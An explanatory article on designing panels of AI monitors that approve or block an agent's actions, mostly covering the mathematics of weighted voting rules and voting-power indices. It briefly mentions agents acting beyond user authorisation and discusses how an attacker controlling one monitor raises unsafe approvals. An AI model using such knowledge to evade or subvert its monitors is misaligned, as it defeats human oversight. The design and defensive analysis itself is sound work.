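# Weighted voting in panels of AI monitors: how much of the influence distribution is lost

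## How a panel of AI monitors reaches a decision

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by paying an invoice, deleting a file, sending a message or changing a program. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often require a proposed action to pass a check before it runs. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, calls this check a pre-action gate and defines it as having fixed, predictable behaviour.

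A gate can use a panel of monitors to decide whether to run a proposed action. Each monitor is a model, a classifier or a hand-written rule engine that evaluates the action and votes to approve or reject it. The gate then runs or stops the action based only on these votes and a rule that its designer fixed in advance.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to pay a supplier. One monitor checks the payee, account number and amount against the invoice e-mail, another against the company's vendor record, and a third against the supplier's web portal. Each monitor signs its verdict, and the gate releases the money once the approvals satisfy the panel's decision rule. A monitor that crashes, refuses to answer or misses the deadline counts as not having approved, so the gate's decision depends only on which monitors approved.

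Researchers who study the oversight of untrusted AI models more often have a monitor return a suspicion score than a vote, and they use the score to choose what a human will audit. A vote carries less information than a score, but voting lets a designer write the panel's entire decision rule as a list of sets of monitors, and an existing branch of mathematics applies to such lists.

### Where such gates run in 2026

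Coding agents are the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a panel with one member, a separate reviewer agent that approves or denies requests from Codex, the company's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may work freely. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a two-stage classifier, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast filter checks each risky action, and a slower stage that reasons step by step rechecks whatever the filter flagged. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this mode is now on by default for most subscribers, but enterprise customers still have to switch it on.

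Google chose a stricter combination for the agent in its Chrome browser. A separate model approves or vetoes each proposed action, and a classifier that looks for planted instructions in web pages can also stop an action (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

These products run one or two model checks per action. Larger panels appear in toolkits, official advice and research. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) lists majority voting across models as a defence against tampering with an agent's memory, and "quorum logic" for approval workflows. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a human for high-stakes ones. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber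 agency and one of the partners, announced the guidance on 1 May. Outside action approval, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, report that fixed model panels are increasingly used to check facts, review code and grade other models' answers.

### Weights and quotas

An approval rule is a fixed list of the sets of monitors, called approving sets, whose approval lets the action run. The list must meet two conditions. First, an action that nobody approves does not run, and one that everybody approves does. Second, an extra approval never stops an action that would otherwise run. Zanolini points out that the second condition lets the gate act as soon as an approving set has formed, because no later vote can undo it. Mathematicians have studied such lists since the 1940s, mostly with legislatures and shareholder meetings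 in mind. They call the lists simple games and the approving sets winning coalitions.

The most familiar approval rules use weights. The designer gives each monitor a weight of zero or more and sets a quota, and the action runs when the weights of the approving monitors add up to at least the quota. Kurz (2020), in *Are Weighted Games Sufficiently Good for Binary Voting?*, writes such a rule as [q; w1, ..., wn], with the quota q first and the n weights after it. For a panel of five, four examples are:

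- [1; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], under which one approval is enough;
- [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], a majority vote;
- [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], under which all must approve;
- [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], with one heavier monitor, which needs the company of just one other, while the four light monitors can overrule it only by all approving together.

In this notation, the two stages of Claude Code's classifier form the rule [1; 1, 1], because an action runs if either stage clears it. Chrome's two checks form the rule [2; 1, 1], which requires both to clear an action.

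### What a higher quota buys and costs

A panel can make two kinds of error. An unsafe approval lets a bad action run, and a false block stops a good one. If the weights stay the same, raising the quota can only reduce the number of sets of monitors whose votes are enough to approve an action, so unsafe approvals can't increase and false blocks can't decrease.

How steep the exchange is depends on the monitors. Li and Hai illustrate their theory with a panel of five in which each monitor approves 80% of good actions and 25% of bad ones. If the monitors also err independently of one another, which real models often do not, the error rates follow from simple counting:

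| Rule | Approves when | Unsafe approvals (share of bad actions) | False blocks (share of good actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | any one approves | 76.3% | 0.03% |
| [2; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | any two approve | 36.7% | 0.7% |
| [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | any three approve | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| [4; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | any four approve | 1.6% | 26.3% |
| [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | all five approve | 0.1% | 67.2% |
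| [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] | the heavy one and another approve, or all four light ones | 17.4% | 11.9% |
| [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] | the heavy one and two others approve | 6.5% | 22.2% |

Unanimity stops two good actions in three, as the last column shows. Which row is best depends on how common bad actions are and how much harm each error does. Li and Hai combine both into one number, κ (kappa), which is the odds that a proposed action is bad multiplied by the harm of an unsafe approval relative to a false block. The best rule minimises the false-block rate plus κ times the unsafe-approval rate. They prove that the best threshold never falls as κ rises. Among the five equal-weight rules in the example, majority is best for κ between about 0.19 and 2.3, four approvals are best from there up to about 28, and unanimity is best only above that. If one proposed action in a hundred is bad, a κ of 28 means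 that an unsafe approval does roughly 2,800 times as much harm as a false block. That ratio may be realistic for a large bank transfer, but it probably isn't for most edits to a code repository.

In this example, the heavier monitor in [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] is no more accurate than the others, so the panel approves more bad actions and blocks more good ones than it would under a plain majority. If that monitor instead approved 95% of good actions and only 5% of bad ones, the weighted rule would approve 3.8% of bad actions and block 3.1% of good ones, compared with 6.1% and 3.5% for a majority vote of the same five monitors.

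Raising the quota from 4 to 5 with these weights also gives the heavy monitor a veto. The four light monitors now fall one short even when they all agree, so nothing runs without the heavy monitor's vote. A monitor has a veto whenever the weights of all the others add up to less than the quota. Besanson proves a version of this for gates in which every check is supposed to have a veto. A weighted sum gives every check a veto exactly when the quota exceeds the largest total the panel can reach with one check missing.

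Measurements on real models show the same exchange. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* is a useful case because it changes nothing but the quota. In that 2026 study, three AI judges graded 1,000 mathematical proofs. Moving from a majority to unanimity raised precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, by 0.111, and lowered recall, the share of correct proofs that the panel accepts, by 0.135. (Precision also depends on how many of the proofs are wrong to begin with, so it does not convert directly into a rate of unsafe approvals.)

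Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, varied the size of the panel instead. They formed every possible unanimous panel from six open models and had each panel accept or reject 492 database queries written by AI models. They determined which queries were correct by running each one on ten test databases. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five judges accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, since each added judge could veto a query. Panels that included the weaker models tended to do worse than others of the same size, so a panel's performance depends on its members as well as its quota.

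In Claude Code's gate, the slower second stage makes the decision more permissive. With the fast filter alone, Anthropic measured false blocks on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. Letting the slower stage overturn the filter cut this to 0.4%, but the gate also missed more dangerous actions. Misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The estimate from 52 cases is rough, but misses rose on both sets. A false block does fairly little harm here, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another route, whereas in a payment system a blocked invoice may have to wait for a person.

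### Why influence matters besides accuracy

Error rates are measured on test cases, and they can change when an attacker studies the panel and adapts. A designer may therefore also want to know how much the panel's decision depends on each monitor, which can be calculated from the voting rule alone.

Giving one monitor too much influence creates a single point of failure. If an attacker gains control of one of the five monitors in the table and makes it approve everything, unsafe approvals under a majority vote rise from 10.4% to 26.2%. Under [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], they rise from 17.4% to 68.4% if the attacker controls the monitor with weight 3. Where one approval is enough, controlling any monitor lets the attacker get every unsafe action approved. A veto creates the opposite risk, because anyone who can cause the monitor that holds it to reject can halt all the agent's work. The joint guidance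 published by the Australian Signals Directorate advises against relying on any single security mechanism, and a panel whose decisions nearly all follow one member comes close to doing that, however many other monitors it has.

A monitor with too little influence wastes money and time. Under the rule [6; 2, 2, 2, 2, 1], the fifth monitor has a positive weight but never affects the decision. Any three of the others reach the quota of 6 without it, and two of them plus the fifth reach only 5. An operator could delete the fifth monitor without changing any decision.

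Weights are a poor guide to influence. The heavy monitor in [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] holds three sevenths of the total weight, yet its vote settles the outcome in 14 of the 16 ways the other four can vote, while each light monitor's vote does so in only 2 of 16. Indices of voting power turn such counts into shares that add up to 1, and these shares form the panel's influence distribution. A designer can set requirements for this distribution first, such as that no single model hold more than a third of the influence, and then look for a voting rule that meets them.

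### The case for weighted rules, and its price

Kurz gives several reasons why organisations might restrict themselves to weighted rules. People understand them, they are easy to implement, and they are already common. He puts the most stress on their short descriptions. A weighted rule for n monitors takes n + 1 numbers, a weight for each monitor and a quota. A general rule may need a list whose length grows exponentially with n, because n monitors form 2^n different sets. Even if the list includes only the smallest approving sets, it can still run to 184,756 entries for 20 monitors. A weighted rule for the same panel takes 21 numbers, few enough for an auditor to read. An operator who wants a more cautious panel can raise the quota and leave the weights alone.

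The drawback is that some sensible rules cannot be expressed with weights. Suppose two monitors read the invoice e-mail and two read the vendor record, and the gate approves when at least one reader of each document approves. Kurz lists this pattern among the four-voter rules that no choice of weights can reproduce. The four monitors occupy equivalent positions, so any reasonable index gives each a quarter of the influence. The weighted rule [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] also gives each a quarter, so it matches the original rule exactly by that measure. However, it lets a payment through when only the two invoice readers approve, and one forged invoice may fool both.

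A designer who uses only weighted rules therefore needs to know which influence distributions those rules cannot produce, and how close the nearest weighted rule comes to each. The invoice example also raises doubt about whether a weighted rule can safely replace a rule without weights, even when it produces the intended distribution.

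## Which approval rules can be written with weights and a threshold

A panel of four monitors might let an action run when monitors 1 and 2 both approve it, or when monitors 3 and 4 both do. A company might choose this rule if it buys two separate review services, each with one monitor for the payee and one for the amount. It would accept a complete review from either service, but not one approval from each.

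No weights produce this rule. Suppose there were weights w1 to w4 and a quota q. The pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} are each enough for approval, so w1 + w2 and w3 + w4 are each at least q, and the four weights total at least 2q. But neither {1, 3} nor {2, 4} is enough, so w1 + w3 and w2 + w4 are each less than q, and the same total is less than 2q, which is a contradiction. The argument holds for any weights, including fractions and negative numbers.

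The invoice rule from the previous section fails for the same reason. We can number its monitors so that 1 and 3 read the invoice e-mail, and 2 and 4 read the vendor record. Then {1, 2} and {3, 4} each cover both documents and are enough to approve, while {1, 3} and {2, 4} each cover only one and are not. These four facts lead to the same contradiction as before.

### The trading test

The proof works because the two lists of sets use every monitor equally often, and the same idea extends to longer lists. A trade is a pair of lists, one of j approving sets and one of j non-approving sets, in which each monitor appears as often in one list as in the other. A list may repeat a set. Moving monitors between the approving sets turns them into the non-approving sets without changing the total weight. If the rule could be written with weights and a threshold q, that total would have to be at least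 j times q before the trade and less than j times q after it, which is impossible. A single trade therefore proves that a rule cannot be written this way.

Conversely, if a rule allows no trade of any length, weights for it exist. Elgot and Chow proved this much less obvious result in 1961 in threshold logic, the theory of switching circuits whose output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. Taylor and Zwicker proved it independently for voting in 1992. *Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) compares the two literatures and shows that they cover the same objects under different names.

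Suitable weights exist exactly when every approving set can outweigh every non-approving one, which gives one inequality for each such pair of sets. In the pair-or-pair rule, {1, 2} must outweigh {1, 3}, so w2 must exceed w3. But {3, 4} must also outweigh {2, 4}, so w3 must exceed w2. *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games and Integer Weights* (Kawana and Matsui, 2021) derives the general result from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. The lemma implies that if no weights satisfy all the inequalities, some of them can be added together, with repeats if necessary, so that the weights cancel and leave the false statement 0 > 0. The sets in those inequalities form a trade.

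A designer can use a standard linear-programming solver to find weights or show that there are none. If there are none, a trade exists that anyone can check by counting. According to Kawana and Matsui, an algorithm that Peled and Simeone published in 1985 determines whether weights exist in time polynomial in the length of the list of smallest approving sets. That list can be very long, but this is not a problem for a panel of five or ten monitors.

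*Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) examines a construction that other mathematicians had proposed for building new weighted rules from old ones. In all but one boundary case, a trade between two approving and two non-approving sets shows that the resulting rule cannot be written with weights and a threshold.

### How long a trade may have to be

The test can prove that a rule has weights because the search for trades has a limit. Taylor and Zwicker showed that for n monitors it is enough to check lists of up to 2^(2^n) sets, which is more than four billion sets for five monitors. Gvozdeva and Slinko (2009), in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*, reduced the limit to (n + 1) · n^(n/2), or about 335 sets for five monitors.

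Kawana and Matsui lowered the limit further, to the largest determinant possible for a square table of zeros and ones with n + 1 rows. Determinants appear because they give the solution to the linear equations for how often each set must appear for the weights to cancel. The limit is 5 sets for four monitors, 9 for five, 32 for six, 56 for seven and 144 for eight.

These are upper limits, and most rules without weights have much shorter trades. Still, no fixed length is enough for panels of every size. Gvozdeva and Slinko constructed rules whose shortest trade has at least (n − 1)/2 sets, rounded down, in each list, so the necessary length grows at least in proportion to the panel's size.

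Kawana and Matsui use similar determinants to bound how large the weights need to be. Every weighted rule for five monitors can be written with whole-number weights no larger than 5 and a quota no larger than 9. For eight monitors, no weight has to exceed 42, according to an earlier enumeration by Kurz that they tabulate. Weighted rules are therefore short to write down in practice, because they need only a few small numbers.

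### Ranking the monitors

Trades show that a rule has no weights, but a ranking of the monitors, which Isbell introduced in the 1950s, gives a designer a better feeling for what is unusual about the rule. Monitor i is at least as useful as monitor j if i can always stand in for j. That is, whenever adding j to a set that contains neither makes the set sufficient for approval, adding i does too. A rule is complete if every two monitors can be compared this way, so that the whole panel can be ranked, with ties allowed.

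Every weighted rule is complete. If i weighs at least as much as j, replacing j with i never lowers a set's total weight, so i is at least as useful. Freixas and Kurz (2018) give the same argument in *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* and count complete rules among the natural extensions of weighted ones.

The pair-or-pair rule is not complete, because whether monitor 1 or monitor 3 is more useful depends on who else has approved. If only monitor 2 has approved, adding monitor 1's approval satisfies the rule and adding monitor 3's does not. If only monitor 4 has approved, the reverse is true.

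Freixas and colleagues recount that a rule is complete exactly when no one-for-one trade between two approving sets leaves both insufficient. The pair-or-pair rule fails this test because trading monitor 2 from {1, 2} for monitor 3 from {3, 4} leaves {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which are both insufficient.

Kurz considers it reasonable to assume an ordering of the voters in many applications. This is convincing for shareholders or states of different sizes, but less so for AI monitors. The assumption fits a panel whose members differ only in quality, such as three strong models and four weaker ones, but it often doesn't fit a panel of specialists. Under the invoice rule, once one invoice reader has approved, a reader of the vendor record completes the approval, while a second invoice reader adds nothing. The reverse is true if a reader of the vendor record has approved first, so neither kind of reader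 ranks above the other. Any result that covers only complete rules, which require such an ordering, therefore excludes this kind of panel.

### Complete rules without weights

Every complete rule for five or fewer monitors can be written with weights and a threshold. The first exceptions appear with six monitors. In one example, monitors 1 and 2 are strong models, monitors 3 to 6 are cheaper ones, and an action runs when at least three monitors approve, including at least one strong model. The ranking is clear because the two strong models are equally useful and each is more useful than any cheaper one. No weights and threshold can reproduce this rule, but a designer could easily choose it without suspecting that.

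A trade proves that no weights and threshold can express this rule. The sets {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} are each enough for approval. Regrouping the same six monitors gives {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, and neither is enough, because the first has too few approvals and the second has no strong model. The ranking can't be used to detect this trade because it depends only on one-for-one swaps, and the trade exchanges one strong monitor for two cheap ones.

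The difficulty disappears if the rule instead requires approval from both strong models and at least two of the cheap ones. This rule can be written as [8; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The two strong models and two cheap ones reach exactly 8, while one strong model and all four cheap ones reach only 7. Similarly, a United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and the consent of all five permanent members. Freixas and colleagues write these two conditions as a single weighted rule with weight 7 for each permanent member, weight 1 for each of the others and a quota of 39. Weights can express a rule that requires every member of a group and a minimum number of votes overall, but often can't if the rule requires only at least one member of the group along with that minimum.

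Canada's rule for amending its constitution is a real example of the latter kind. At least seven of the ten provinces must approve an amendment, and together they must have at least half the population. Freixas and colleagues apply the rule to an old census in which Ontario had 34% of the population and Quebec 29%. With those figures, a group of seven provinces has at least half the population if and only if it includes Ontario or Quebec. The smallest such group, Quebec and the six smallest provinces, has 50%.

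Canada's constitutional amendment rule, which requires approval from at least seven of the ten provinces with at least half the population, cannot be written with weights and a threshold. Suppose two sets of seven provinces can each approve an amendment, one containing Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and the other containing Ontario. If the first set trades British Columbia and Alberta for Ontario, it has both Quebec and Ontario but only six members. The second set then has eight members but, in the example that Freixas and colleagues use, only 37% of the population. Neither set can now approve an amendment. Under a weighted rule, the first set could fail only if British Columbia and Alberta together weighed more than Ontario, and the second only if they weighed less.

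### What testing pairs of sets can establish

Both of these trades involve only two approving sets, which raises the question of how much can be learned from pairs alone. *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* (Einy and Haimanko, 2026) explains what it means for a rule to pass the pair test. The paper extends Isbell's ranking from single monitors to sets of monitors: set A is at least as useful as set B if A can replace B alongside any group of the remaining monitors without losing approval. A rule passes the pair test exactly when, for every two sets, at least one is at least as useful as the other.

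Passing the test is a much stronger property than being complete. In the six-monitor example, one can rank any two monitors, but not monitor 1 against the pair {5, 6}. If monitors 3 and 4 have approved, adding monitor 1 is enough, but adding {5, 6} is not, because the panel still lacks a strong model. If monitor 2 has approved, adding {5, 6} is enough, but adding monitor 1 is not, because that makes only two approvals.

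For panels of up to eight monitors, a rule can be written with weights and a threshold exactly when it passes the pair test. Freixas and colleagues checked every complete rule for eight voters by computer and found that all 13,445,024 without weights fail the test. Rules that are not complete also fail, through a one-for-one swap. The test also gives the right answer for a panel of any size with only two kinds of monitors, interchangeable within each kind. Many AI panels may fit this description, for instance if a developer runs several copies of one strong model and several of one cheap model.

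With nine or more monitors, a rule can pass the test and still have no weights. Einy found such a rule in 1985, and Gvozdeva and Slinko give another. They start from the weights 1, 2, 5, 6, 10, 106, 105, 100 and 101 for monitors 1 to 9. The rule accepts every set with a total above 112 and rejects every set with a total below it. Exactly eight sets total 112. The rule accepts {4, 6}, {2, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 4, 8} and {1, 5, 9}, and rejects {1, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} and {3, 4, 9}. Each monitor occurs equally often in both groups, so this is a trade with four sets on each side, which rules out any weights for the rule. No trade with three or fewer sets on each side exists.

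The example is artificial, since it differs from a weighted rule only in how it treats eight sets out of 512. Other enumerations also suggest that the pair test misses very little. Freixas and colleagues counted 89,337,562 complete rules for fifteen voters of three different kinds. Only 879,989 have weights, and only 188 of the rest pass the pair test. A rule that passes therefore probably has weights, but a designer should still run the linear program before relying on it.

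### How many rules have weights

The following counts treat two rules as the same if they differ only in how the monitors are numbered, and include rules under which some monitors have no effect. Most come from Kurz and Napel (2017), *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*. The weighted count for nine monitors comes from Kurz's later paper and is slightly higher than Kurz and Napel's 989,913,344.

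| Monitors | All approval rules | Complete rules | Weighted rules | Share of complete rules that are weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 28 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 5 | 208 | 117 | 117 | 100% |
| 6 | 16,351 | 1,171 | 1,111 | 94.9% |
| 7 | more than 470 million | 44,313 | 29,373 | 66.3% |
| 8 | more than 10^18 | 16,175,188 | 2,730,164 | 16.9% |
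| 9 | more than 10^35 | 284,432,730,174 | 993,061,482 | 0.35% |

With up to three monitors, every approval rule can be written with weights and a threshold. With four, three rules cannot, and the same trade rules out all three. If the monitors are suitably numbered, each of these rules accepts {1, 2} and {3, 4} and rejects {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The rules differ only in whether they accept neither, one or both of {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Accepting neither gives the pair-or-pair rule, and accepting both gives the invoice rule.

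After that, the share of rules that can be written with weights and a threshold falls quickly. With five monitors it is still more than half, but with six it is only about 7%. Among complete rules the decline starts later and is just as steep, and with nine monitors only one complete rule in 286 can be written this way.

The counts give every rule the same importance, but nearly all of the 284 billion complete rules for nine monitors are arbitrary lists that nobody would have a reason to choose. The counts therefore don't show that a designer with nine monitors will almost always need something other than weights. They also don't show how different the excluded rules are from weighted ones. Gvozdeva and Slinko's example is excluded, for instance, but it is almost weighted. The table does show that a designer who has at most five monitors and can rank them loses nothing by using weights.

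### Combining several weighted votes

Taylor and Zwicker showed that every approval rule can be written as a conjunction of weighted rules, even if no single set of weights and quota can express it. Each monitor votes only once, and the gate checks the same approvals against each weighted rule, which has its own weights and quota. The action runs only if the approvals satisfy every rule.

*On the Construction of High Dimensional Simple Games* (2016) describes a construction that starts from the largest rejected sets of monitors, meaning those that become sufficient as soon as any other monitor approves. For each such set, the gate holds a vote that passes if at least one monitor outside the set approves, and it requires every vote to pass. Each vote gives a weight of 1 to monitors outside the set and 0 to those inside, with a quota of 1. Any insufficient set lies inside one of the largest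 rejected sets, so it fails the corresponding vote. Any sufficient set contains at least one monitor from outside each of them, so it passes every vote.

In the pair-or-pair rule, the largest rejected sets are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so the construction gives four votes. Kurz uses only two, [2; 2, 0, 1, 1] and [2; 0, 2, 1, 1]. The pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} each reach 2 in both votes, while {1, 3} is rejected because it reaches 3 in the first but only 1 in the second. A rule's dimension is the smallest number of votes needed to express it, so weighted rules have dimension 1 and the pair-or-pair rule has dimension 2.

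For some rules the dimension is very large. Suppose the pair-or-pair rule is extended to twenty monitors in ten pairs, so that an action runs when both members of any pair approve. Each largest rejected set contains exactly one monitor from each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 such sets. Suppose one weighted vote rejected two of them that differ in at least two pairs. Swapping members between them could then give each set a complete pair. Their combined weight would not change, so the vote would still have to reject at least one of them, although the rule approves both. A single vote can therefore reject at most two of the 1,024 sets, and only if they differ in just one pair. The rule needs 512 weighted votes, and the number doubles with every pair added.

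If the gate can combine votes with "or" as well as "and", ten votes are enough, one for each pair, and the action runs if any of them passes. For the original four monitors, the two votes are [2; 1, 1, 0, 0] and [2; 0, 0, 1, 1]. But *A note on the growth of the dimension in complete simple games* (2020) restates the known result that some rules need exponentially many weighted votes, however they are combined with "and" and "or". It also proves that the dimension can grow exponentially even for complete rules with only two kinds of voters, so being able to rank the monitors does not guarantee a short description.

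Finding the shortest conjunction is also hard. *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games* (2016) cites a proof by Deĭneko and Woeginger that it is NP-hard to decide whether a conjunction of k weighted votes really needs all k of them, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. The number of weighted votes needed is at most the number of largest rejected sets, and *On Covering Codes and Upper Bounds for the Dimension of Simple Games* (2016) aims to tighten this limit for rules in general. A designer only needs a form of the rule that is short enough to read, even if it isn't the shortest, and rules that people devise for a purpose usually have one.

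Two weighted votes that must both pass are enough to express most of the examples in this section. The rule for two strong and four cheap models is the conjunction of [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], which requires three approvals, and [1; 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0], which requires approval from at least one strong model. The invoice rule combines a vote among the invoice readers with one among the readers of the vendor record. Canada's rule combines a count of provinces with a count of people, and a panel could similarly combine a count of approvals with a sum of weights that reflect each monitor's accuracy.

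A third vote allows for another level of seniority. Freixas and Kurz describe hierarchies, familiar from cryptography, that require a certain number of approvals from the top level, more from the top two levels together, and still more from the top three. Each requirement is a weighted vote with weights of 1 and 0. The number of votes depends on how many kinds of monitors there are, and adding monitors of the same kinds does not increase it. *Simple games with minimum* (2025) studies this relation for rules that have a single smallest approving combination of kinds. A third vote can also serve as an override, as in the European Council, where a proposal is approved if it passes either the third vote or both of the other two.

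Such combinations are still fairly compact and easy to adjust. Two votes among six monitors take 14 numbers, compared with 7 for one vote, and an operator can raise one quota without changing the other, for example to require approval from both strong models instead of one. However, a single weight no longer describes each monitor. A strong model has weight 1 in both of the votes above and a cheap one has weight 1 in only one of them, but these weights alone don't show how much more the strong model's approval counts.

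## How a monitor's influence is measured

Counting a monitor's swings gives a general measure of its influence. A swing is a case in which changing one monitor's vote changes the panel's decision while the other votes stay the same. Swings depend only on which sets of monitors a rule approves, so they can be counted for any approval rule. Weights are less general, because many rules have none and others combine several weighted votes, each with its own weights. In a panel of n monitors, the other n − 1 can vote in 2^(n − 1) ways, so a monitor can have at most that many swings.

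### Counting swings: the Banzhaf index

Kurz uses the rule [3; 3, 2, 1, 1] as an example. Monitor 1 can approve an action alone. If it rejects, monitor 2 needs the support of monitor 3 or monitor 4, because those two reach only 2 without it. The swings are:

| Monitor | Other monitors approving when its vote decides | Swings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none; 2; 3; 4; 3 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3; 4; 3 and 4 | 3 |
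| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

There are two ways to turn these counts into an index:

- raw Banzhaf index of monitor i = (swings of i) / 2^(n − 1)
- Banzhaf index of monitor i = (swings of i) / (swings of all monitors together)

The raw values here are 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The panel has ten swings, so the normalised values are 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10. Lionel Penrose proposed the raw index in 1946. It attracted little attention until John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s, according to Napel's survey of the field, *Voting Power* (2017).

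If each of the other monitors votes by tossing a fair coin, all 2^(n − 1) combinations of their votes are equally likely, and the raw index is the probability that monitor i's vote decides the outcome. Napel also relates the raw index to how often the panel's decision matches a monitor's vote. If that monitor votes by coin toss too, the probability of a match is 1/2 plus half its raw index. This is 13/16 for monitor 1, while a monitor with no swings matches the decision half the time by chance.

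Normalising makes the values add up to 1, which is necessary for comparing shares of influence, but the values then no longer show how often a monitor's vote is decisive. For example, Monitor 1 has half of the panel's swings, but its vote is decisive in five cases out of eight. Napel therefore advises care with the normalised form. From here on, "Banzhaf index" means the normalised form unless stated otherwise.

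### Counting orderings: the Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954. They imagined voters declaring their support one after another, and credited the voter whose support completed a winning coalition. A monitor's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all n! orderings of the n monitors in which its approval completes an approving set.

Four monitors have 24 orderings. Under [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], monitor 1 completes the set in all 12 orderings where it comes first or second, because no other monitor can meet the quota alone. It also completes the set in the 2 orderings where it comes third after monitors 3 and 4. Monitor 2 completes the set in 6 orderings, and monitors 3 and 4 in 2 each. Dividing these counts by 24 gives index values of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

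The table of swings gives the same result if the swings count unequally. Suppose s other monitors approve when monitor i has a swing. Those s monitors can come before i in s! orders, and the rest can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders, so the swing counts for

s! · (n − s − 1)! / n!

and the index is the sum of these amounts over all of i's swings. With four monitors, a swing counts for 1/4 if none or all of the others approve, and for 1/12 if one or two do. Monitor 1 has one swing of the larger kind and four of the smaller, which makes 7/12. With five monitors the contrast is greater. A swing counts for 1/5 at either extreme, but only for 1/30 if two of the other four approve.

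This weighting follows from a probability model. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) puts both indices in one framework, in which all voters share an approval probability p and vote independently given p. Setting p to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf model, and drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley-Shubik model. In the Shapley-Shubik model, the chance that s particular monitors approve and the other n − s − 1 reject is the average of p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s − 1) over all values of p, which equals the factor above.

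For a panel, p can stand for how harmless an action looks. Nearly all monitors approve when p is close to 1, and nearly all reject when it is close to 0. Any two votes on the same action therefore have a correlation of 1/3 in this model, whereas in the Banzhaf model they are uncorrelated.

### The distance between two distributions

Since the two indices disagree slightly about [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], their values can illustrate how to compare influence distributions:

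| Monitor | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.017 |

The total deviation is the sum of the last column, which is 1/6 before rounding. The largest deviation is the biggest entry in that column, 1/12. These are the Manhattan and Chebyshev distances between the two distributions. Because each distribution adds up to 1, the gains of some monitors equal the losses of the others. Half of the total deviation is therefore the share of influence that would have to move between monitors to turn one distribution into the other, and the total deviation is always at least twice the largest deviation.

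Both measures can hide large relative changes for small monitors. If one monitor's influence falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the two changes count the same, although the second monitor's influence has doubled. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, therefore adds the largest ratio between corresponding values, which is 2 here. A designer who includes a minor monitor for a specific purpose should probably also check that ratio.

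### Why weight is not influence

Suppose three voters hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them form a majority, so each has a third of the influence by either index. Napel uses this example to show that a voter with more than three times another's weight may have no more influence.

A monitor can also have a positive weight but no influence. Petróczy recalls that Luxembourg had votes in the Council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972 but could not affect any outcome. The fifth monitor in [6; 2, 2, 2, 2, 1] is in the same position, as the first section explained. If the quota falls from 6 to 5, any three monitors can meet it but no two can, so the rule becomes a simple majority. The fifth monitor's influence then rises from zero to a fifth, with the weights unchanged.

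The quota also matters when every monitor has swings. In the next table, the weights stay at 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 while the quota rises from 4 to 7. The heavy monitor has 42.9% of the total weight throughout.

| Quota | Chance that the heavy monitor's vote decides (raw Banzhaf) | Banzhaf index, heavy | Banzhaf index, each light | Shapley-Shubik index, heavy | Shapley-Shubik index, each light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
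| 4 | 14/16 | 63.6% | 9.1% | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | 11/16 | 47.8% | 13.0% | 60% | 10% |
| 6 | 5/16 | 29.4% | 17.6% | 40% | 15% |
| 7 | 1/16 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

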